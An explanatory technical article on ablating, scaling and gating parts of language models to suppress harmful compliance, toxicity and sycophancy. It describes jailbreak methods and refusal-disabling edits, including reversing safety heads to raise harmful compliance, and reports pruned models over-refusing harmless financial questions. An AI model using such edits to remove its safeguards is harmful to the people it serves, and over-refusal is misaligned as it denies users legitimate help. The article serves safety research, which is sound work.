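# Scaling Down or Removing Parts of a Language Model to Suppress Unwanted Behavior

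## What can be changed inside a model, and how

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After training, it may still do things its developers do not want, such as explaining how to build a weapon when the request is disguised, producing insults, or answering in the wrong language. Developers usually respond with more training, but they can instead find the parts of the trained network that contribute most to the behavior and change only those. *Hard ablation* removes a part's contribution entirely. *Soft reweighting* changes how strongly a part contributes, by scaling its contribution, forcing it to a chosen value (clamping), or acting only on inputs that a detector picks out (conditional gating).

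Scaling down or removing parts of a model requires access to its internals, so the published experiments come mostly from open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. It is not yet known how far their results apply to the largest commercial systems.

### The parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector called the *residual stream* from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, one can isolate a single part's contribution and remove it. Below, a *component* is any part that one can change separately.

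*Attention heads* move information between token positions. Each head uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head draws from each earlier token, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix determines what it adds to the stream. Software usually stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. Each head therefore adds o = W·z to the stream, where W is its output block and z is its weighted mix of values.

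A head's attention pattern can be changed separately from its value and output matrices. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in a small model with fixed averages halfway through training, and left the value and output matrices working normally. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.77 percent. In some models, including Qwen, several heads share key and value matrices, so editing those matrices affects all of those heads. Each head has its own output block, which makes that block the convenient place to intervene.

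After the heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of several thousand *neurons*. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the stream at its own token position, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. Unlike a head, it cannot compare tokens. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses this difference to explain how models refuse. In this account, some heads attend to the harmful word in a request ("bomb" where a matched harmless prompt has "model"), later neurons strengthen this signal, and other heads turn it into a refusal.

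All these matrices consist of *single weights*, and changing a few of them can have a large effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced compliance with harmful requests by setting roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights to zero, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model of 8 billion parameters. Zeroing the wrong weights can do far more damage. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that produce extreme activations in the model OLMo-1B, and its perplexity rose 3,663-fold. Zeroing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect in five other models, so size alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance.

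A *feature* is a direction in the model's activation space, not a built-in part of the model. Neurons often respond to several unrelated subjects, so researchers find features by training a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activations with a few active units, each of which has its own direction. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) took features for "French" and "San Francisco" in a Gemma model and looked for the five attention heads whose output aligned most closely with each. A feature can be broader than its label suggests. When they reversed the "San Francisco" heads, the model listed New York and London among the cities of California.

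Finally, one can change a *connection*, meaning what one component passes to one particular later component, without changing its effect on the others. Connections can also be used to find heads. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) scored them to locate the heads behind a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's refusals) that only puts a harmful request in the past tense.

### One formula for turning a component up, down or off

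Every constant intervention on a component's output fits one line:

**new output = g·o + (1 − g)·μ**

Here o is what the component would normally add, g is a number called the *gate*, and μ is a fallback value. The fallback is either zero or the component's average output over a set of texts. For a single weight, o is the weight itself and μ is zero.

Suppose an attention head pushes the residual stream toward compliance with strength 6 on prompt A, 1 on prompt B, and 2 on average over ordinary text.

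| Gate g | Prompt A, μ = 0 | Prompt A, μ = 2 | Prompt B, μ = 0 | Prompt B, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

When μ is zero, the gate scales the head's whole output, but when μ is the average output, the gate scales only the difference from that average. This is why doubling the gate lowers the head's output on prompt B, where the output is below average. With either choice of μ, setting g to 0 makes the head add the same amount on every prompt, so its output no longer carries any information about the input. Using the average usually disturbs later layers less than using zero. Clamping is the case where g is 0 and μ is any chosen value.

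A gate of −1 keeps the head in place but reverses its effect, so this "soft" change can alter the model more than removing the head would. Su and colleagues applied this gate to their five "French" heads and asked the model 3,188 questions in French. The share it answered in French fell from 85.35 to 1.66 percent.

Removing a component and scaling it down are points on one scale, and the same procedure can lead to either. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) fitted gates to improve two related models at recognizing medical jargon. The gates on one head and one MLP layer went to roughly zero in the medically trained model, but settled at 0.39 and 0.27 in the general-purpose model.

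The formula gives the exact amount a component adds to the stream, but not the effect on later layers. Those layers rescale the stream and pass it through nonlinear functions, so halving a head's output need not halve the behavior. Later components also change their own output in response. Chu and colleagues measured this response by running a harmful prompt but replacing the harm-detecting heads' output with their output on the matched harmless prompt. In five of six models, that swap alone closed between 19.5 and 34.6 percent of the gap between the two prompts in how strongly the refusal heads pushed toward refusal. In Llama 3, it closed 0.7 percent. Keng and Sun's gates avoid this problem because they scale only a component's direct contribution to the answer scores, and later layers still receive the original output.

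### What "soft" and "hard" leave undecided

Anyone intervening on part of a model has to decide what value to impose, whether to impose it on every input, and whether to do so in removable code or in the stored weights. These decisions are largely independent, so calling an intervention "soft" or "hard" doesn't specify all of them. When people loosely describe soft changes as reversible and hard ones as permanent, they are often treating the three decisions as one.

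The value is set by g and μ, as described above, though a gate can also be a list of numbers. Park and colleagues give each selected head one multiplier per output channel, which can change the direction of what the head adds as well as its strength.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scales each attention head by a multiplier that depends on the input rather than staying fixed. At each token of the prompt, a small learned function computes the multiplier from the head's query vector, so the same head may run at full strength on one request and well below it on another. The multiplier is always positive, so the method can weaken or amplify a head but cannot completely remove or reverse it. The scaling stops once the model begins its answer, but the effect persists because the model keeps the altered keys and values of the prompt in memory and uses them as it writes.

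As for where the change sits, the simplest arrangement is a *hook*: a piece of code that intercepts a component's output while the model runs and multiplies it by g. Take the hook away and the original model is back. But for a constant gate on a head the hook is unnecessary, since

g·(W·z) = (g·W)·z.

Multiplying the head's output block by g once and saving the result gives the same model as applying g at run time, with no extra code. For example, if W is 2 and z is 3, the head adds 6. With g = 0.5, the stored weight becomes 1 and the head adds 3. Park and colleagues' lists of multipliers can be saved into the weights in the same way, with each multiplier scaling one row or column of the block. For an MLP neuron, the multiplier scales the fixed vector that the neuron adds. If the fallback is an average μ, the constant (1 − g)·μ must also be added to a bias term. A gate that depends on the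 input can't be saved into the weights this way, because its multiplier changes with the input and the stored matrix is fixed.

Whether a change is soft (scaling) or hard (zeroing) doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Chu and colleagues first doubled the output of their detection and refusal heads at runtime, then wrote the scaling into the weights and tested the result as a new model. Keng and Sun zeroed heads and MLP layers during a run to see what the model lost, without changing any learned weights. Park and colleagues attached multipliers while fine-tuning the model to refuse, then detached them, so the finished model contains only the new weights.

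Anyone who knows g can undo a stored scaling by dividing the scaled weights by g. If g was 0, the original weights can't be recovered from that copy of the model.

### From compression to safety, and the tests this adds

Researchers first put gates on attention heads to make models smaller and to find out what heads do. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask of 0 or 1 on every head of a translation model and of BERT, an early language model. When they removed self-attention heads one at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 made a significant difference, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. When they removed heads together, they could prune up to 20 percent in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT with no noticeable loss. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*,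 learned a gate for each head, the same for every sentence, with a penalty that pushed the gates toward zero. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, and BLEU, the standard translation score, dropped by 0.15 points. Researchers later became interested in using heads to control behavior. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this shift and cite 2025 work by Basile and colleagues in which suppressing 32 heads cut toxic output by 34 to 51 percent.

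Pruning for safety uses some of the same mathematics as pruning for size. To rank heads, Michel and colleagues computed how fast the model's error would change as each head's mask moved away from 1. One forward and one backward pass give this slope for every head. Orgad and colleagues score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the error, which gives the same slope with its sign kept. Their purpose is nearly the opposite, though, because pruning for safety targets components whose removal changes one thing, rather than components whose removal changes nothing, and that is harder to verify.

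An edit must reduce the unwanted behavior, including under attack, because tests with plain requests may not reveal a change. Before any editing, five of the six models that Chu and colleagues studied already gave safe responses to at least 99 percent of plainly harmful prompts. They also tested each edited model against newly computed adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimized to defeat refusal. Under these attacks, editing raised safe responses from 77 to 98 percent in Llama 3, but only from 10 to 18 percent in Guanaco, which had little refusal behavior to amplify.

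Whether an edit appears to preserve a model's other abilities depends on how they are measured. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the critical weights of OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, meaning it had largely lost the ability to predict text. Its accuracy on a four-option science quiz fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, so someone who checked the quiz alone might have thought the damage was moderate. An edit can also do harm by making a model too cautious. After Chu and colleagues' edit, Mistral refused 48.3 percent of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 31.6 percent.

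Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a great deal. Other components can also shift their contributions after an ablation, without retraining, and make up for part of what was lost (*self-repair*). A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no part in the behavior.

**Further training does not bring it back.** Orgad and colleagues' pruned models fail this test, though they do well on the first and fairly well on the second, where the largest loss is in following instructions. Fine-tuning on a few harmful requests with compliant answers largely restored the behavior. The researchers take this as a sign that pruning had disrupted the production of harmful text but left the underlying knowledge in place. Chu and colleagues did not test their scaled weights this way. A runtime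 hook has a related weakness. The operator can reattach it after fine-tuning, but by then the heads it acts on may serve a different function.

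## Removing components outright

The procedure for removing components is much the same whether they are weights, neurons, connections or attention heads. Developers collect examples of the unwanted behavior and a *retain set*, examples of ordinary behavior that the edit should preserve. They score each component by how much it contributes to the unwanted behavior, exclude those that also matter for the retain set, and remove the rest. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen components from a fresh copy of the model. If that has the same effect, the scoring did not identify components specific to the behavior.

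Orgad and colleagues suppressed harmful responses by zeroing a tiny share of a model's weights. Their study shows the details best because they carried out all of these steps.

### Choosing the weights

A model that refuses harmful requests produces few examples of the behavior that developers want to remove. Orgad and colleagues therefore disabled each model's refusals before recording its answers to 412 harmful requests. They kept another 100 requests for tuning the method. Their retain set was 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, without its safety-related prompts. A retain set of 128 examples worked less well, and one larger than 412 brought no meaningful improvement.

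The score starts from the model's loss on a harmful response, L = −log p(response | prompt), which is low when the model is likely to give that response. For a weight W, the score is

**I = W · ∂L/∂W**

averaged over the examples. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I. Take a weight of 0.5 with a slope ∂L/∂W of −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful response less likely. If the slope were +0.2, zeroing the same weight would make the harmful response more likely. Only weights with negative scores are therefore candidates for removal. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the weights with the most positive scores, and the models refused less often.

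This score is only an estimate. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a slope describes small changes and can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly nonlinear model. The score is also calculated for each weight as if all the others stayed in place, but the edit removes tens of thousands at once.

For the retain set, Orgad and colleagues compute the same product but ignore its sign, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary tasks in either direction is worth protecting. They then subtract one list from the other:

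**weights to remove = (top fraction q by harm score) − (top fraction p by retain score)**

If weights A, B and C lead the harm ranking and B is also on the protected list, only A and C are set to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list of candidates held 0.004 percent of the weights (q) and the protected list held 0.07 percent (p), about 17 times as many. In two Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the protected list was ten times as long as the list of candidates. The researchers tried many pairs of p and q on the tuning requests, and an automated grader scored harmfulness from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 1 (full and specific compliance). Among the pairs that kept this score below 0.1, they chose the one that left the model best at trivia questions.

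Removing components without a list of those to protect can badly damage a model's other abilities. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed between five and ten attention heads that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model uses for trivia questions. Its scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks fell from between 18.6 and 66.2 percent to zero. When they did the same to the 7-billion-parameter version, two scores rose by 7 to 10 points and the other two fell by less than 3. A list of components to protect in one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even within the same family.

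### What the edit did to harmful responses

Under a moderately strong attack, pruning cut the harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to almost zero for Qwen 2.5 14B. It also slightly reduced the models' ordinary abilities. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 percent, its average on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 63 to 58 percent, and its perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. Qwen's losses were similar.

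A pruned model might score lower on harmfulness only because it refuses more often. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues combined the attack with one that disables refusal inside the model. On requests from a separate dataset, pruning then lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the measured harmfulness remained. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). With refusal disabled, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

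The results looked much better on the tuning requests, which came from the same dataset as the pruning examples. The best settings cut harmfulness on those requests by 92 to 97 percent under the same combined attack, while trivia accuracy fell by no more than 10 points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of settings, but a developer who tests only on requests like those used for pruning is still likely to overestimate the effect.

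How well pruning works also depends on the type of attack. Attacks that combined translation with role-play lost more than 99 percent of their effect on all three models. An attack that fills a very long prompt with examples of compliance lost 93 to 95 percent of its effect on the Qwen models, but only 44 percent on Llama. With a shorter version of that prompt, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 against 0.218).

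For the random control, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen weights from each matrix, matched in size to the ones they had pruned. This changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary ability, so the number of weights removed does not explain the result. But the test is easy to pass, since removing almost any 0.001 percent of a model's weights has no visible effect.

They also ran a harder control, in which they kept the top-ranked weights and removed an equal number of the next-ranked ones. Harmfulness fell less than when they removed the top-ranked weights, and the gap was widest under the strongest attack. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that support harmful responses and weights that don't.

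Random controls matter more when the edit is larger. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 7.88 percent, averaged across models and rules, when the 1 percent of a model's units most involved in a grammatical rule were fixed at an average value. Doing the same to random units lowered accuracy by 5.82 percent, so most of the drop had little to do with which units the researchers chose.

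### Effects on other harms and on harmless requests

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether different types of harm depend on the same weights. They scored weights using examples of one type, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as privacy violations. They left out any example that involved both. Pruning for one type substantially reduced nearly all the others, including types as different as malware and hate speech. The weights removed for different types of harm also overlapped considerably, but they hardly overlapped at all with the weights that matter for trivia questions. A developer may therefore not need examples of every type of harm, but this method probably can't remove one type of harmful response and leave the others alone.

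The effect also spread to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers tested this with ordinary questions about financial advice, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

| Response to harmless financial questions | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B refuses | 2.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B refuses | 0.0% | 1.4% |
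| Qwen 2.5 14B apologizes first | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B refuses | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B apologizes first | 0.0% | 45.9% |

The pruned Llama model had become almost useless for this subject, although its benchmark scores had fallen only slightly. The retain set may be partly responsible. It contained no safety-related prompts, so it did little to preserve the model's performance on harmless requests that come close to a refused topic.

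Something similar happened when the researchers asked models to explain why a request was harmful, a task that content moderators might need. After pruning, Llama went from refusing half of these prompts to refusing all of them, and Qwen 14B went from refusing 1 percent to 99 percent. Ordinary users could no longer get the explanations, but most of the ability to produce them had survived. When the researchers got around the refusals, the explanations were still fairly good. Llama's were rated 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6, and Qwen 14B's were rated 3.9, down from 5.0.

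Pruning the harmful-response weights in only a few layers would not have worked. In either Qwen model, no block of layers up to half the model's depth was enough. In Llama, one block of 16 of its 32 layers was enough, but no block of eight within it came close. By contrast, pruning refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal as fully as pruning them throughout the model.

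### Why some behaviors separate and others do not

The same procedure failed on factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and pruned the ones that contributed most to the answers. In all three models and across a range of settings, the ability to produce harmful responses fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. Factual recall probably depends on weights that much of the model's other behavior also uses. If so, no list of protected weights can make it possible to remove factual recall and keep the other behavior.

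Whether harmful responses can be separated seems to depend on how developers trained the model. OLMo 3 7B is useful here because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while trivia accuracy fell by no more than 10 points. The last column gives the same measurement after the researchers disabled refusal, which they did only for the three copies trained to follow instructions.

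| OLMo 3 7B after | Reduction, refusal intact | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Further pretraining | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Once the model had been trained on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making it refuse more, and less than half of the effect remained when refusal was disabled. After preference training, in which the model learns to favor one answer over another, pruning also damaged its ability to write the harmful response. A version of Mistral 7B that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training resembled the model before preference training. For that version, the reduction was 90.4 percent with refusal intact and 39.7 percent with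 it disabled.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that safety training gathers the weights behind harmful responses into a smaller and more separable group. Every later copy of OLMo has also had other kinds of training, and nobody has yet run the stages with and without the safety data. Size also seems to matter. In Qwen 2.5 models, the researchers could not separate harmful responses from ordinary ability at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but with a significant loss of ordinary ability, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. On this evidence, pruning is least promising for small models and for models without safety training.

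### Removing connections

Attention heads and MLP layers are much larger than single weights, and each is more likely to serve several purposes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Removing a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing the components of the other tasks. With a different scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. The components identified for different tasks included largely the same MLP layers, which explains the result.

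Removing a small set of attention heads can impair one capability while leaving others mostly intact. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut performance on grade-school mathematics by 40.6 percent and on general tasks by 1 percent. Zeroing five random heads cut the mathematics score by 6 percent.

One way around the problem is to cut single connections instead of whole components. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, did this to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Small, an early model with 11,611 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. Instead of scoring the connections one by one, they learned which ones to cut. Each connection had its own gate between 0 and 1, and all gates began at 1. Training then adjusted them to minimize

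**loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · penalty for cuts**

The first term serves the same purpose as the retain set. The second rewards the model for getting worse at predicting toxic comments from an internet forum. The penalty grew during training, so the search first found cuts that worked and then dropped the unnecessary ones. Gates could take values between 0 and 1 during the search, but the researchers rounded each one to 0 or 1 at the end.

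When zero replaced the value carried by each cut connection, the search cut 12 connections. The average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts fell from 0.458 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the prompts that had produced the most toxic text, it fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The loss on ordinary text rose only slightly, from 4.264 to 4.280.

Fine-tuning on the same two goals removed far more toxicity than cutting the 12 connections, bringing the average down to 0.009, but it made the model much worse at continuing normally after a toxic passage. The model's loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage rose from 4.617 to 7.402, whereas cutting the connections left it almost unchanged at 4.623. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show how many cuts a modern model would need.

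### Removing neurons

Li and Subramani found that neurons were much more specific to a task than heads or MLP layers, but the important neurons varied from one example to the next. In the median case, only 3.9 percent of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered in at least half of the others. An edit based on a few examples may therefore miss neurons that matter in other examples.

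Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, used neurons to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way to a user who is wrong. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, one with a correct premise and one with a false premise, and gave each neuron the score

**I = c · Δa**

Here Δa is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, and c measures how strongly the neuron pushes the next word toward "No" rather than "Yes". A neuron whose activation changes a lot with the false premise but which pushes toward neither word gets a score near zero.

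Researchers tested the edit by letting the model answer a factual question correctly, then having a user question the answer and suggest a wrong one. The unedited Qwen 3.5 2B gave in on 36.7 percent of 30 questions. After the researchers zeroed 20 neurons, it gave in on none, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 10 percent. In Qwen 3 4B, removing 50 neurons reduced the rate from 60 to 16.7 percent, and the model still hedged its answers. Sycophancy in the larger model seems to depend on more than those 50 neurons.

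Removing just ten of the neurons also stopped the smaller model from correcting false claims in a user's first message, so the edit did not make it more truthful in general. Its correction rate on 200 such prompts fell from 51.5 percent to zero. Doubling the output of the ten neurons raised the rate to 88 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons make the model doubt whatever claim it has just read or made, which helps when the user is wrong but hurts when the model has already given the right answer.

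Some of the neurons also had a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. Across 16 prompts with false premises, removing one neuron changed the model's response to one prompt, removing another changed its responses to two, and removing both changed its responses to five. Testing neurons one at a time would underestimate this pair's combined effect.

Removing high-scoring neurons also doesn't always change the behavior. The researchers tested eight behaviors in Qwen 3 4B and found high-scoring neurons for all of them, but removal affected only sycophancy and refusal. For refusal, zeroing the top 50 neurons reduced the model's preference for opening with a refusal by 64 percent, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. For the other six behaviors, including factual recall and the choice between English and Chinese, removing the top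 50 had no effect. The researchers' explanation is that those neurons respond to the prompt, while attention produces most of the behavior. Results also vary by model family. In Gemma 2 9B, removing neurons had no effect on refusal, however many the researchers removed.

### Removing attention heads that suppress refusal

Removing a component can also strengthen a behavior that developers want, if the component was suppressing it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for such components in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether it will refuse. In models with weak safety behavior, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.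 The models had apparently detected the harm but answered anyway.

To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each head's contribution to the residual stream at the point of the drop. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Removing 3 percent of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10 percent. Before any treatment, two of the models in the study gave harmful answers to 19 to 38 percent of the requests in two test sets.

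Besides removing heads, the researchers rescaled the output to keep its overall size stable and prevent the model's text from breaking down. They did not generate answers with 10 percent of heads removed, because removing that many can break down the text even with rescaling. They warn that the heads may serve other tasks and that self-repair may limit the effect of removing them, and they recommend a small amount of targeted retraining as the more practical remedy.

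### What to put in the component's place

Researchers sometimes replace a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input (*resampled replacement*), instead of with zero or its average output. Each option preserves and destroys different things.

Suppose a head's output is a single number that always lies between 9 and 11. Only the variation around 10 carries information about the prompt. Replacing the output with zero removes this variation, but it also removes the constant 10 that later layers were trained to receive. Replacing it with its average removes only the variation.

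Now suppose another head outputs 0 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half. Its average is 5, a value that never occurs when the model runs normally, so average replacement may disrupt later layers too. Resampled replacement always supplies a realistic 0 or 10, but the value doesn't depend on the current prompt, so half the time later layers receive the wrong value. Since the value also changes from run to run, resampling is better suited to testing a component than to editing a model permanently.

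Li and Janson call the loss of real information *deletion* and the harm done by a misleading substitute *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

**a\* = the constant a that minimizes the average loss when the component always outputs a**

Gradient descent searches for the best constant to replace the component's output, starting from the average output. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement, such as a resampled output, is an average of the expected losses of many constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

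Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero replacement, 33.0 percent as much as average replacement and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods therefore came from the substitute value, not the lost information.

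To suppress a behavior, it makes sense to fit the constant on the retain set, because a constant fitted on examples of the behavior would preserve as much of it as a constant can. For the same reason, an ordinary average should come from texts that do not show the behavior.

The choice between zero and an average value often makes little difference, though. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares replacing single weights with zero and with the average weight of the same matrix, in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. The size of the disruption typically differed by about 2 percent, because the average weight was close to zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that performance fell by 36.3 percent when its five mathematics heads were replaced with averages, compared with 40.6 percent for zero, a difference within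 the variation between runs.

The choice between zero and average replacement tends to matter more when a component's average output is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares the two methods across seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were close to zero and the two methods gave almost the same pattern of results, with correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. In GPT-2, where many averages were far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Li and Janson also found their large differences in GPT-2, so the choice may matter less in newer models than their results suggest.

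The choice of replacement values matters much more when researchers replace most of the model and keep only the components they believe a task needs. In one such test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the model kept its prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with resampled values. When the researchers instead removed the selected components and kept the rest, the three methods' results differed by no more than seven points. Zeros looked best in the first test because they also turned off the components that normally counteract the prediction.

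Setting components to zero is sometimes the more disruptive choice in this kind of test. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), it meant keeping more components to maintain performance.

The replacement value can also change which components a search selects. When Li and colleagues repeated their toxicity experiment with average values in place of zero, the search cut 84 connections instead of 12. Toxicity fell further, to 0.280, and the loss on ordinary text improved slightly, from 4.264 to 4.180. They also gave toxic text slightly less weight in this search, so the replacement value may not account for the whole difference.

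## Scaling, clamping and conditional gating

Soft methods differ mainly in how they set the gate. Some use one number for a whole group of components, some learn a number for each component, and some use a detector to intervene on only a minority of inputs.

### One multiplier for a few attention heads

The simplest soft method is Scalar Attention Module Intervention, which Su and colleagues used to reverse the "French" heads in Gemma. It starts from a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept. For safety, they took the average stream on harmful prompts and subtracted the average on harmless ones. They then compared this direction with what each head adds to the stream:

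**head score = average over harmful prompts of cos(head's output, concept direction)**

The method multiplies the outputs of the highest-scoring heads all by the same number, s. Here s is the gate g from the formula above, and the fallback value is zero.

The user has to choose the size of the group and the value of s. Su and colleagues chose the size by looking for a gap between the top scores and the rest, which led them to use five heads for language and reasoning concepts, ten for safety, and three for objects in an image classifier. They found most values of s by trying several.

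The cosine measures only direction, so the ranking ignores the length of the vector a head adds. Suppose head A adds a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3, and head B adds a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. Head A moves the stream by 3 along the concept direction and head B moves it by 0.9, but the method ranks B first.

Su and colleagues got their safety results by using the method to make models less safe. They gave the ten safety heads a negative multiplier and measured how often each model complied with plainly harmful requests.

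| Model | Multiplier | Complies, unedited | Complies, heads reversed | Complies, refusal direction removed from all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1.7 | 0.0% | 71.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen 7B | −0.7 | 7.0% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.8 | 8.2% | 84.3% | 73.0% |

Ten heads therefore have a large influence on refusal in these models, but amplifying them doesn't necessarily make a model safer. When Su and colleagues amplified the heads in Llama 2 and asked for bomb-making instructions, the model repeated "safety" and "cert" over and over, which is harmless but useless as a refusal. Chu and colleagues had more success with doubling, although they chose their heads by a different method.

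Smaller multipliers did less damage and produced small gains. Multiplying five "reasoning" heads by 1.4 raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.6 to 85.4 percent, and a multiplier of 1.2 raised Gemma 7B's from 54.4 to 56.7 percent. Scores on common-sense and coding tests changed by less than two points.

### Learning a separate gate for each component

A single multiplier treats every component in the group alike, even if some matter much more than others. The alternative is to freeze the model's weights and train a separate gate for each component, as Li and colleagues did for the connections in GPT-2. The quantity to minimize is similar to theirs:

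**log-probability of the unwanted text + λ · change in predictions on ordinary text + β · total suppression**

The main difference is the second term, which compares the gated model's predictions with the original model's on a retain set. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The third term sums 1 − g over all the gates. The user chooses λ and β, which set the weights of these two terms.

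Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, trained gates of this kind on MLP neurons. Their method doesn't need a complete list of the material to suppress, because it uses the model's unsupported statements as a clue to where the material lies:

1. Choose 512 prompts on which the model is uncertain and a trusted collection of documents offers little evidence. Let the model answer each one.
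2. Mark the tokens in the answers that the documents don't support and to which the model gives low probability across eight runs with random parts of the network switched off.
3. Score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the marked token's log-probability, ignoring the sign, and summing over the marked tokens. Tokens with clearer signs of error count for more, as do layers where attention is narrowly focused.
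4. Put gates on the top 1 percent of neurons in each MLP layer, which comes to between 3,500 and 4,600 gates in a model of about 7 billion parameters.
5. Train the gates on the three-part objective. If an update would move a gate outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest end of the range.

The last step allows a neuron's gate to end at a fraction such as 0.3 or 0.8, as well as at 0 or 1. The training can't reverse or amplify the neuron's output.

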